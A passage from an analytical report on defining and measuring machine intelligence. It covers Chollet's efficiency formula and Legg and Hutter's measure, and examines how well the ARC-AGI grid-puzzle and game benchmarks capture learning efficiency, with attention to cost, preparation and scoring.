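Here ω<sub>T</sub> is the value of task *T*, θ<sub>T</sub> is its skill threshold, and *P*<sub>C</sub> is the probability of curriculum *C* (*P*<sub>IS,T</sub> denotes the priors). The sum covers only the curricula after which the system reaches the threshold. A second version of the formula replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach.

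For example, the two mushroom sorters from the start of the report both reach 90 percent, system A after ten photographs and system B after ten million. Suppose that the shortest program that sorts mushrooms this well is 1,000 bits long, that value times threshold is 1, and that both systems always succeed. All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
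|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, nearly blank at the start | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| A, with a mushroom handbook | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The nearly blank version of A starts with 100 of the 1,000 bits and gets the other 900 from its photographs. The simplest rule that fits ten photographs, perhaps "red caps are poisonous", leaves out most of the information A needs, so the generalization difficulty is high. With the handbook, A is missing only 200 bits at the start, so the difficulty is at most 0.2.

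System B's photographs include nearly every kind of mushroom, so the simplest program that sorts them all correctly will also sort new ones, and B needs to generalise little. B also learns slowly and needs the same information several times. If System A, which starts nearly blank, reached the threshold with only half of its possible curricula, weighted by probability, its score would fall from 0.70 to 0.35.

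Priors and experience add up to 1 in both versions of A. A system that ends up with exactly this program, without lucky guesses, must have got all its information from these two sources, so the total cannot be much below 1. The two versions therefore differ in score only because of generalization difficulty. Skill that developers supply, whether through a handbook or photographs, lowers the score mainly because it leaves the system with less to work out.

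### What a tester can calculate

Outside invented examples, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because they depend on algorithmic complexity, which no program can compute for every string. Gurevich, a logician, adds that no computable function can even approximate it to within a fixed error for every string. A tester who finds a program that produces a string knows that the string's complexity is at most the program's length, but generally not how much lower it might be.

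Gurevich's second objection, which would remain even if we could calculate complexity, is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. This usually matters little, because switching languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator. But generalization difficulty is a ratio, and adding a fixed amount to its numerator and denominator can change it greatly. If the numerator is 1 bit and the denominator is 100, the difficulty is 0.01. In a language that adds a million bits to both, the difficulty is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost 1.

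One reply is to settle on a single language with as little as possible built into it. Gurevich accepts this in principle, but he concludes that the mathematics inspires the approach and is not its foundation. He also repeats the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's question about what phenomenon in the world the model describes. Chollet himself presents the formula as one useful definition among many, and he calls fully quantifying prior knowledge "generally impractical".

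In practice, Chollet advises testers to hold most of the terms in his definition constant by comparing only systems with similar priors, on the same tasks, at a level of skill that all of them can reach. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience on average. To measure experience, testers still have to find a stand-in, such as the number of actions a system takes in a new game.

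Comparing systems at a fixed level of skill still requires choosing the level, and that choice can change which system is more efficient. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines one student who learns quickly at first but slows down at 90 percent, and another who starts slowly but learns faster beyond that point. The first may be more efficient if the threshold is 80 percent, and the second if it is 99 percent. Chen concludes that the definition assumes a constant learning rate, but it doesn't, because its formula includes a threshold. A claim that one system learns more efficiently than another is still incomplete unless it states the threshold.

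Chen also objects that computers can memorise hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which would make them far more intelligent than people under Chollet's definition. This objection fails because pure memorisation involves no generalization difficulty, and because Chollet counts information rather than time, though he mentions time, computation and energy as other kinds of efficiency that could be added. A better objection is that children learn some things more easily than adults, so the definition would imply that human intelligence declines with age. A defender could answer that fluid ability does decline with age. But most people would count some of an adult's good judgement as intelligence, and the definition leaves it out.

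### Choosing the tasks and their values

Even with perfect measurements, the result would depend on how much the tester values each task. Suppose system M scores 0.6 on learning bookkeeping and 0.2 on learning grid puzzles, while system N scores 0.3 and 0.4. If both tasks have a value of 1, M averages 0.40 and N averages 0.35. If the tester doubles the value of puzzles, M averages 0.50 and N averages 0.55, so N ranks higher even though neither system has changed.

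Chollet accepts this and says that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective. He would value only tasks that matter to people, because human intelligence is itself specialised. He compares it with physical fitness. Scores in running, swimming and basketball would probably correlate, so we could extract a general factor of fitness, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus.

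The mind has similar limits. People are very good at finding a short route through a small number of points on a map. When researchers asked for the longest route instead, people did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest unvisited point.

Taking an average can also lower a system's score when it becomes able to learn more tasks. Chollet defines a system's own scope as the valued tasks that it is able to learn. Suppose a system can learn ten tasks and scores 0.5 on each. If it becomes able to learn ninety more, at 0.3 each, its average falls from 0.50 to 0.32, even though its scores on the original ten have not changed. Chollet's rule that testers should compare systems only over a shared scope keeps the comparison fair but excludes the ninety added tasks. Testers could instead reward breadth, which the formula otherwise does not do, by fixing the scope in advance and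 counting every task that a system cannot learn as zero.

The scope also determines what a tester may infer from a few tasks. If testers could draw tasks at random from the scope, the average score on those tasks would be a fair estimate of the average across the whole scope. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that matter to people, so testers pick tasks by hand. They must then assume that results on those tasks hold for the rest of the scope, and nothing in the formula supports that assumption.

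### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

An earlier definition tries to avoid choosing tasks at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine an agent that acts in an environment, observes what happens and receives rewards. They define its intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here π is the agent and *V* is the total reward, at most 1, that it can expect in environment μ. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *K*(μ) is the environment's algorithmic complexity in bits, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth, and a 20-bit one about a millionth.

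IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure. Chess is a fairly complex environment, so it adds little to the sum, and Deep Blue earns little reward anywhere else. It ranks below a crude agent that records which actions have led to rewards and usually repeats the best one, because that agent can exploit at least some regularities in a great many environments.

Legg and Hutter weight environments unequally because there are infinitely many of them, which rules out equal weights, and because they want to reward agents for preferring simple explanations. For example, someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, even though a polynomial fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

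An agent's priors do not lower this score. If an agent does well everywhere because it contains a gigantic table of answers, Legg and Hutter still call it intelligent, since they care about how well it works. They also deny that using fewer resources makes an agent more intelligent. A rat with human abilities would not be cleverer than a human just because its brain was smaller. Fast learning does raise the score, because an agent that is slow to understand its environment misses rewards while it learns.

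This disagreement with Chollet matters more for testing than for the definition. If a tester could add up performance in every environment, there would be no untested tasks to make inferences about, and it would not matter how the agent got its skill. But testers can only try a sample of environments, and the table might contain only those. Legg and Hutter see the same danger in giving machines human intelligence tests.

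Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence mainly because it is meant to be an absolute scale. He cites the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. A good learner therefore needs assumptions that suit its problems. Legg and Hutter point out that their measure weights problems unequally, so the theorem does not refute it. Chollet notes that the problems in our universe would not be equally weighted either.

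His other, stronger reason is that we would have no interest in a system that could do none of the things we do, and might not even recognise it as intelligent. Legg and Hutter admit they do not know how people would score on their measure, and suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms. A measure that allows this may capture something real, but probably not what people want to know when they ask whether a machine is generally intelligent.

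The universal measure also involves some choice, because complexity depends on the computer that runs the programs. Legg and Hutter concede that using a different computer can change how agents rank, although they expect the effect to be small for capable agents if the computer is simple. The measure is as hard to calculate as Chollet's. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, attempt a practical version and describe the original as computable only in the limit.

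### Is pre-training a prior or an experience?

Chollet assumes for simplicity that a system starts each new task with only its built-in priors. This assumption fits an algorithm that trains a separate network for each game, but not a large language model. Developers train a large language model on an enormous amount of text before users give it new tasks, often with only an instruction and a few examples.

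We could treat the trained model as the intelligent system. What it learned from its training text is then part of its priors, and its experience of a new task is whatever the user provides. Or we could treat the training algorithm as the intelligent system, which makes the text part of its experience. Only information relevant to the task counts in either case, but the two choices give very different scores.

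Suppose again that the solution to a new task is 1,000 bits long. The model learned 600 of those bits from the text, after seeing each one twenty times on average, and learns the other 400 from the user's examples, after seeing each one once. If the text counts as a prior, priors are 0.6 and experience is 0.4. If it counts as experience, priors are close to zero and experience is 12.4. With a generalization difficulty of 0.3 in both cases, the model scores 0.30 by the first method and 0.02 by the second.

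Both methods have merit. We usually apply the first to people. When a nurse retrains as a teacher, we don't count twenty years of earlier reading as part of the training course. Chollet says that his set-up extends to systems that keep learning from one task to the next, and the natural way to do this is to count everything learned earlier as a prior for the next task. The second method is better for comparing ways of building a learner from scratch, because it counts all the data used to produce the learner.

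In theory, counting the text as a prior limits the score of a model that got most of the solution from pre-training, even though priors can never exceed 1 however much text developers use. If pre-training supplied 95 percent of the solution, no more than 5 percent would be left to generalise to, and the score could not be above about 0.05. But applying this limit requires knowing how much of the solution was in the text, and a tester who watches a model master a task from three examples cannot tell whether pre-training supplied a tenth of the solution or nearly all of it.

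The rule about similar priors does not solve this problem either. A person and a language model have very different priors, so testers must either give up comparing them or find tasks on which the difference hardly matters. Chollet looked for such tasks, and the ARC puzzles were his first attempt.

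## ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2: grid puzzles meant to resist preparation

Chollet published his puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in the same year as his definition. The collection is now called ARC-AGI-1 to distinguish it from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that the ARC Prize released in March 2025. Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop started the ARC Prize as a competition, and it later became a foundation. Systems took five years to get a high score on the older set and about sixteen months on the newer one. It is much less clear whether they achieved those scores by learning efficiently.

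### Solving a puzzle

Each puzzle has a few demonstration pairs, each showing an input grid and the output grid that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input, filling in every cell of the output correctly. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a puzzle has at least two demonstration pairs and typically three, and the solver gets two attempts at each test grid. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten values, which people see as colours.

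An invented puzzle has two pairs of input and output grids, all with a black background. The first input has a red shape of six cells at the top, a blue shape of three cells below it, and a single green cell at the bottom. Only the red shape remains in the output. The second input has a green shape of two cells at the top, a red shape of three in the middle, and a yellow shape of five at the bottom. Only the yellow shape remains in the output.

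A solver first has to see the coloured cells as shapes. The solver can then see that the rule keeps only one shape, and has to work out which. "The red shape" and "the top shape" both fit the first pair but fail on the second, while "the largest shape" fits both pairs. If the test grid has a blue shape of seven cells and two smaller shapes, the answer is the blue shape alone on a black background.

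Random guessing is almost no help, because the solver has only two attempts and even a three-by-three output grid can be filled in a billion ways.

### Why a high score was supposed to show efficient learning

Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't simply reuse the answer to an earlier one. Solvers get only two or three example pairs for each puzzle, so they all have about the same small amount of experience with it.

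The puzzles are also meant to equalise priors. They require no language or facts about the world. According to Chollet and colleagues, a solver needs only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as objects, simple spatial relations and counting, which children normally have before age four. A machine may not have this knowledge, so the public training puzzles are meant to expose it to everything it needs. If priors and experience are about equal, differences in score should reflect differences in how well systems generalise.

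Finally, ARC-AGI-2 guards against preparation by keeping two sets of puzzles secret. One has 120 semi-private puzzles, which could leak because testers send them to commercial models over the internet. The other has 120 fully private puzzles, used for the final scores in the competition. Chollet and colleagues treat only scores on these two sets as official.

Inferring general ability from a score then assumes that a developer can prepare for the hidden puzzles only by building a system that learns well from a few examples. Secrecy stops developers from copying answers, but it does not guarantee this, because the hidden puzzles have the same format as the public ones and draw on the same set of ideas. If there are 50 such ideas and each puzzle combines two of them, there are 1,225 possible pairs. A developer who generates ten practice puzzles for each pair would cover every pair on the hidden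 test with 12,250 puzzles, without having seen any of the test. If each puzzle combines four ideas, there are 230,300 combinations, and the same plan requires more than two million puzzles. How well the test resists preparation therefore depends on how varied the puzzles are and how much practice material a developer can generate.

The human results show that people can solve the puzzles, but they are weaker evidence of how well a typical person does. Two people took the private ARC-AGI-1 test and scored 97 and 98 percent. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them solved, so a puzzle could have qualified even if eight out of ten people failed it.

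### Brute-force search

The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the hidden puzzles with a program that hardly learned anything. The winner wrote a set of basic grid operations, such as rotating the grid, cropping it or picking out the largest shape. For each puzzle, the program tried sequences of these operations until it found some that turned every demonstration input into the right output, then applied those sequences to the test grid.

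A set of 100 operations allows 100 million sequences of four. A computer that checks a million sequences a second can check them all in under two minutes, but it would need more than eleven days for sequences of six. If the programmer notices that three of the operations often occur together and adds the combination as a single operation, many six-step solutions become four-step ones. So a developer can raise the score by paying for more computation or by thinking harder about grid puzzles, and neither makes the program better at learning.

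Chollet's formula counts the operations as priors but does not count the search, because the program gets no more information about the puzzle than a person does. A blind search with few priors could therefore look like a very efficient learner. The foundation later found that the entries in the 2020 competition, which all relied on some form of brute-force search, had together solved 49 percent of the hidden puzzles. Brute-force search, which is not considered generally intelligent, could thus reach about 50 percent on ARC-AGI-1.

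A recent program of this kind is much cheaper. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). It contains no neural network and uses evolutionary search to improve its candidate solutions, preferring short programs that account for the examples. They report that it solves 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles at $0.000035 each. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24 percent, though on private puzzles.

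### Training on the puzzle itself

The team that won first prize in the 2024 competition scored 53.5 percent on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with *test-time training*. This method keeps adjusting the neural network for each new puzzle, using the demonstration pairs as training data, whereas an ordinary network stops changing once its training is over.

Three pairs are very little to train on, so developers generate more from them. They rotate or reflect all the grids of a puzzle in the same way, or swap the colours throughout. Using all eight orientations turns three pairs into 24, and recolouring gives thousands. The system then trains on these pairs, predicting each output from its input, before it attempts the test grid.

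This looks more like what Chollet wanted to measure, because the system does gain a skill from a handful of examples during the test. But the developers build in the knowledge that a rotated puzzle is still a valid puzzle, and the network has usually had long training on similar puzzles beforehand. NVARC, which won in 2025, used the same general method with large amounts of synthetic data (computer-generated practice puzzles). It scored 24 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for only 20 cents of computing per puzzle, excluding the cost of the earlier practice.

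Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network that gives some idea of how much of a score can come from the puzzle alone, without any practice. It has 76,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, while large language models have many billions. For each puzzle, it starts from random values and searches for the most compact description of that puzzle, using no other data. This takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card. CompressARC solves 20 percent of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4 percent of those in ARC-AGI-2. Apart from the assumptions in the network's design, all its skill comes from the demonstration pairs and the test input, so its 20 percent on ARC-AGI-1 is arguably better evidence of efficient learning than scores two or three times as high.

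### OpenAI's o3 and the cost of a puzzle

Large language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 until OpenAI trained models to reason at length before answering. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize announced that a preview version of one of these models, o3, had made a "breakthrough". It scored 75.7 percent on the semi-private puzzles within ARC Prize's spending limit, and 87.5 percent when OpenAI used 172 times as much computation. The best competition entry that year scored more than 20 points below the lower of these results.

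The foundation first estimated that the cheaper run cost about $20 per puzzle, which implies roughly $3,400 per puzzle for the expensive one. At those rates, OpenAI would have spent about $340,000 more on a set of 100 puzzles to solve 12 more of them, or nearly $29,000 for each additional one. The foundation later raised its cost estimates about tenfold. It had estimated that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

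OpenAI had trained o3 on about three quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles are meant to teach the priors, and it doesn't explain why o3 did so much better than earlier systems trained on the same material. The result is good evidence that o3 could find rules it had not seen before, but poor evidence of the efficiency the test was supposed to measure.

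### ARC-AGI-2: from 3 percent to 95

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but more complex rules. In May 2025, the best reasoning models solved about 3 percent of it. If a high score on ARC-AGI-1 had shown a general ability to learn from a few examples, or even just to solve grid puzzles, we would have expected higher scores on ARC-AGI-2.

However, the comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because the foundation looks for puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". Suppose a model can solve 75 percent of the grid puzzles that people find easy. If designers write 400 such puzzles and keep only the 100 that the model fails, it scores zero on the new test, although its ability has not changed. The foundation did not filter its puzzles this crudely, but a low score on puzzles chosen with current systems' weaknesses in mind still understates what those systems can do.

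Scores later rose. The table lists ARC-AGI-2 scores from late 2025 and the cost of running each system. The Claude model's figure comes from ARC Prize, and the others come from Chollet and colleagues.

| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC (competition winner) | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 |

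A *harness* is the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. The company Poetiq built a harness that has the model propose a solution, check it, and use what went wrong to improve the next attempt. For every 100 puzzles, this raised the cost from $81 to $3,100 and the number of puzzles solved from 31 to 54, so each additional solution cost about $131. The score rose even though the underlying model was the same, so the score alone is not a reliable measure of the model's learning ability.

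Systems often use far more computation than a puzzle requires. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000 on the same puzzle.

Repeated attempts like Poetiq's are useful because a system can test each proposed rule against the demonstration pairs and reject any rule that gives a wrong output. Mathematics and programming often allow similar checks. A manager deciding whom to promote gets no such signal for months, if at all. Chollet and colleagues conclude that current reasoning systems can reliably automate a task if their training data cover the subject well and the task gives feedback that a program can verify. This suggests that ARC scores may predict performance fairly well on other tasks with quick, reliable checks, and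 less well on the rest.

By July 2026 the cost had fallen too. In the commentary *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto puts OpenAI's model above 90 percent on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 at a negligible cost per puzzle. In September, OpenAI listed a score of 95 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in its own table of results. Objections to the price of o3 do not apply to these scores, but it is still unclear how much the developers' preparation contributed to them.

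### The 2026 competition

The ARC Prize competitions limit computation much more strictly than the leaderboard for commercial models. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the competition budget as $50 for 120 puzzles, or 42 cents each, and lists commercial systems if a whole run costs less than $10,000. The 2026 target in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* was 85 percent on the private puzzles within the competition's limits.

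In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues thought that reaching this accuracy was mainly an engineering problem, but that reaching it efficiently would take "fundamental science and new ideas". Four teams did so before the end of the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results that the foundation released on 4 December. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent, up from the previous year's winning score of 24.03 percent. A press release from the Austrian initiative she worked with, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, adds that 3,543 teams took part and that her system used open-source AI and ran without internet access.

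This is the strongest result on either set of puzzles, because the puzzles were private and the budget was small. It shows that a high score doesn't require enormous computation during the test. Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation, so some of the new ideas may have been found. But the budget covers only what a system does during the test. Teams could spend as much as they liked on preparing it, and could start from open models that other organisations had trained at great expense. A drop in the cost of answering can therefore mean that systems have become better learners, or that developers are doing more of the work before the test.

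### Small models that do little else

Some systems with no claim to general intelligence do well on the puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC data alone. It solved about 76 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, the same score that o3's cheaper run achieved on a different set. Training the model and producing all the answers took a little over four hours on a single processor. On ARC-AGI-2, the model solved about 17 percent of the puzzles, and a group of eight such models solved about 22 percent.

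Cognizant's researchers had set out to build a program to guide an evolutionary search, and needed the small model only to supply it with candidate solutions. They then used human insights about grids to redesign the model around the structure of the puzzles. It tracks each cell's position in two dimensions, trains on altered copies of the examples, and ranks several candidate answers before choosing one.

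Other small models show the same pattern:

| Model | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | 20% | 4% |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 45% | 8% |
| Cognizant's model | 75 million | about 76% | about 17% |

The Tiny Recursive Model, which won the foundation's paper prize in 2025, makes a first guess at the output grid and then improves it in up to 16 rounds. In a similar project, described in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model for an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the demonstration pairs of the puzzles it would have to solve but not their test answers. The 67 cents covered both training and generating the answers. Vakde remarks that the training puzzles contain every concept that the evaluation puzzles require. If so, the model only has to recognise known concepts in new combinations on the evaluation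 set, not form new ones.

These developers used public evaluation puzzles and could see how every design change affected the score, which is one reason for caution. Suppose a developer tries 20 designs that would each solve 70 percent of such puzzles in the long run. On a set of 400 puzzles, luck alone will raise the best of the 20 scores to about 74 percent, if the designs' errors are independent. So selecting the best design may account for a few points, but not for most of a 76 percent score. Performance also doesn't depend on the puzzles being public, since Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69 percent on the competition's ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard.

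These models show that a score of 76 percent on ARC-AGI-1 alone isn't enough to conclude that a system could learn bookkeeping, or even read a sentence. Cognizant likewise says that specialised models can't replace large general ones across every task.

A defender of the test can fairly reply that the small models learn efficiently, from a few hundred puzzles instead of much of the internet, but lack range. But Chollet's definition concerns efficiency *over a range of tasks*, so a score on grid puzzles is evidence of general intelligence only if we assume that efficient learning of grids carries over to other subjects.

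That assumption is more plausible for some systems than for others. Nobody designed the first large language models around grids, so when one of them learned to solve the puzzles, its success was some evidence of a broader ability. Cognizant's model has no abilities outside grids, so its score can't be evidence of a broader ability. Case and Danger's program is somewhere in between. After they adapted it to a different problem, it rediscovered known equations in physics, biology and business from sparse, noisy measurements, so the method evidently works on more than grids. But the program did not work out on its own how to learn about a new subject, since Case and Danger adapted it.

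### Right answers from unintended rules

A correct grid doesn't guarantee that the solver found the intended rule. In the invented puzzle above, "keep the largest shape" and "keep the colour that fills the most cells" both fit the two pairs and give the right answer on the test grid. They differ only when several small shapes share a colour. If a grid has one blue shape of seven cells and two green shapes of four cells each, the intended rule keeps the blue shape, and the other keeps the two green ones.

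The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleagues investigated how often this happens in a 2025 study of reasoning models, including o3. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format built around 16 basic concepts, such as inside and outside or same and different. They asked the models and a group of people for both the output grid and the rule in words. The researchers judged whether each stated rule expressed the intended concept, fitted the examples in an unintended way, or was wrong.

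When the models received the grids as text, the best of them produced correct grids about as often as people did. But the rules they stated expressed the intended concept considerably less often than people's rules did, and relied more on surface features such as the numbers that stand for the colours. When the models received the grids as images, they produced far fewer correct grids, yet a substantial share of their stated rules were right but not applied correctly. A score based on grids alone therefore overestimated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and underestimated it with images.

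The rule in a model's explanation may not be the one it used, and the same is true of people. The study is therefore better evidence about the explanations than about the process behind them. It matters in practice because an unintended rule that works on the test may fail on a slightly different task where the intended rule would still work. If two solvers have the same score but only one often relies on unintended rules, we should expect that one to do worse on new tasks.

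### What frontier models had learned about the format

The foundation found direct evidence of preparation when it tested Google's Gemini 3. The foundation's tests present each puzzle as rows of digits, with instructions that mention neither ARC nor colours. Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning nevertheless matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, the colours ARC uses for those digits. Chollet and colleagues infer that the model's training data contained a lot of ARC material.

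By itself, this shows only that the model recognised the format. Knowing that 3 stands for green doesn't help it find a rule, and there is no sign that it had seen the hidden puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also claim that models can now overfit to the puzzles without memorising any of the test. In ordinary overfitting, a system memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, which hidden test puzzles would expose. But if the public and hidden puzzles are very similar, a model with enough practice on the public kind will do well on the hidden kind too, so keeping the test puzzles hidden no longer exposes the overfitting. They say this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or on purpose, but they can't tell how much it adds to the scores.

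Without such an estimate, a score of 95 percent could have very different explanations. A developer could narrow them down by comparing two copies of a model, one trained with ARC material and one without. If the second scored 90, preparation would hardly matter, but if it scored 30, most of the 95 would reflect practice. Only the companies that train these models can easily run the experiment, and even they would struggle to remove every discussion and imitation of the puzzles from internet text.

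### Reporting cost and issuing new versions

The foundation has responded to these problems in two ways. First, it now plots every score against cost per puzzle, on the grounds that intelligence includes solving problems with few resources. This accounts reasonably well for differences in computation, because readers can compare systems at the same price and see that Poetiq's 54 percent and NVARC's 24 percent are different kinds of achievement.

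Cost per puzzle includes the cost of answering but leaves out preparation, such as the system's training, the practice puzzles and the developers' time. Vakde's 67 cents covers everything except the developer's own work, whereas the price of a GPT-5.6 answer leaves out most of what it took to make that answer possible. Adding the whole cost of training would not be fair either, because developers train a large model for many other purposes, and nobody knows what share to assign to grid puzzles. Cost per puzzle also falls as hardware improves, even if the system is no better at learning.

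The foundation's other response is to replace each set of puzzles as developers catch up with it. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. On this view, the evidence about general ability is whether designers can still find such tasks, so no single score has to settle the question. Each new version serves as a held-out test of the systems that did well on the last one.

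This is a better argument than any that relies on one set of puzzles, because developers can't practise on a test that doesn't exist yet. But a new version is most informative in its first weeks, before anyone has trained on it, and the scores that companies advertise a year later are much weaker evidence. The result also depends on which tasks the designers choose, so a low first score proves that a weakness exists but doesn't show how common such weaknesses are.

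ARC-AGI-3, which replaced the static puzzles with interactive games in March 2026, provided a check of this kind. Alberto notes that GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on it while scoring above 90 percent on both sets of grid puzzles. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the new scores also depend on how many actions a system takes compared with a person, so they are not comparable with the old ones. A score of 7.8 percent therefore does not mean that the model could finish only about 8 percent of the games.

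## ARC-AGI-3: scoring how few actions a system needs to learn a new game

In ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, a system has to learn an unfamiliar game by playing it, and extra actions lower its score. Testers can therefore count how much experience a system used on a new task. They could not do this with the grid puzzles in the earlier ARC benchmarks, which gave the solver all the evidence at the start. Of the three benchmarks, ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how Chollet defined intelligence. Within six months, the best score rose from below 1 percent to either 62.7 or 99.9 percent, depending on how much the software around the model let it remember.

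### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The instructions tell a model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how its replies will be used.

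In the public game ls20, the player has to discover that the arrow keys move a small blue and orange square. Moving the square onto a switch changes an icon on the far side of the screen (Banwait, 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*), so a player who watches only the square will conclude that the switch does nothing.

Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers rely only on core knowledge, which here includes simple physics and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They leave out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go".

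The games also have to differ from each other. As a practical check, the designers ask whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50 percent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. If so, the games are probably too similar. This check catches only near-duplicates. For example, two 200-line solutions that share 180 lines can be merged into a 220-line program, which is 45 percent shorter than the original 400 lines, so both games pass.

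The foundation's division of the games is a stronger safeguard. Only 25 games are public, while 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less than it did with the grid puzzles, where it was good preparation because the public and hidden sets were so alike.

### How the score works

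The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the system took to finish it, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

Where a person needs 10 actions, a system that also takes 10 scores 100 percent. One that takes 20 scores 25 percent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 percent. An unfinished level scores zero. The cap prevents a system that finds a two-action trick on one level from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The foundation's own equation squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132 percent, but its explanation gives 115 percent as the maximum.)

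The 1 percent case should rarely occur in the foundation's tests, because testers stop a model once it has used five times as many actions on a level as the median human. The lowest score for a finished level is therefore about 4 percent.

The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the system finished. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that plays the first three levels at the human baseline and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 percent. A system that wins the game by finishing all five levels, but takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each, scores only 25 percent.

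The total is the average over all games, so very different performances can produce the same number. A system that learns slowly but across every game could score 7.8 percent by finishing every level with about 3.6 times the baseline number of actions. A system that learns quickly but only in a few games could get the same total by playing about four of the 55 semi-private games perfectly and scoring zero in the others.

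### Who the human baseline represents

Ten members of the public tried each game at a test centre in San Francisco, without instructions or practice. A game qualified if at least two of them finished every level. So the foundation's statement that humans can solve all the games is true of people as a group, but a typical person would not finish all of them.

For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they took and uses the upper median as the baseline, which is the third-best result when there are four or five finishers. The foundation adopted this baseline, like the current cap, after the launch. The baseline becomes more demanding as a game goes on. If all ten people finish the first level but only the four best players finish the last, the baseline rises from the sixth-best result in the group to the third-best. The last level also carries the most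 weight.

The formula also penalises uneven play. Someone who takes half the baseline number of actions on one level and twice the baseline on an equally weighted level scores 115 and 25 percent, an average of 70 percent. These effects, together with unfinished levels, help explain why OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester's score at 48 percent, based on the foundation's logs of human play. The foundation has not confirmed the figure, and OpenAI had an interest in a lower standard for comparison. Still, a score of 100 percent clearly represents much better play than the average tester's.

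### The scores from March to December

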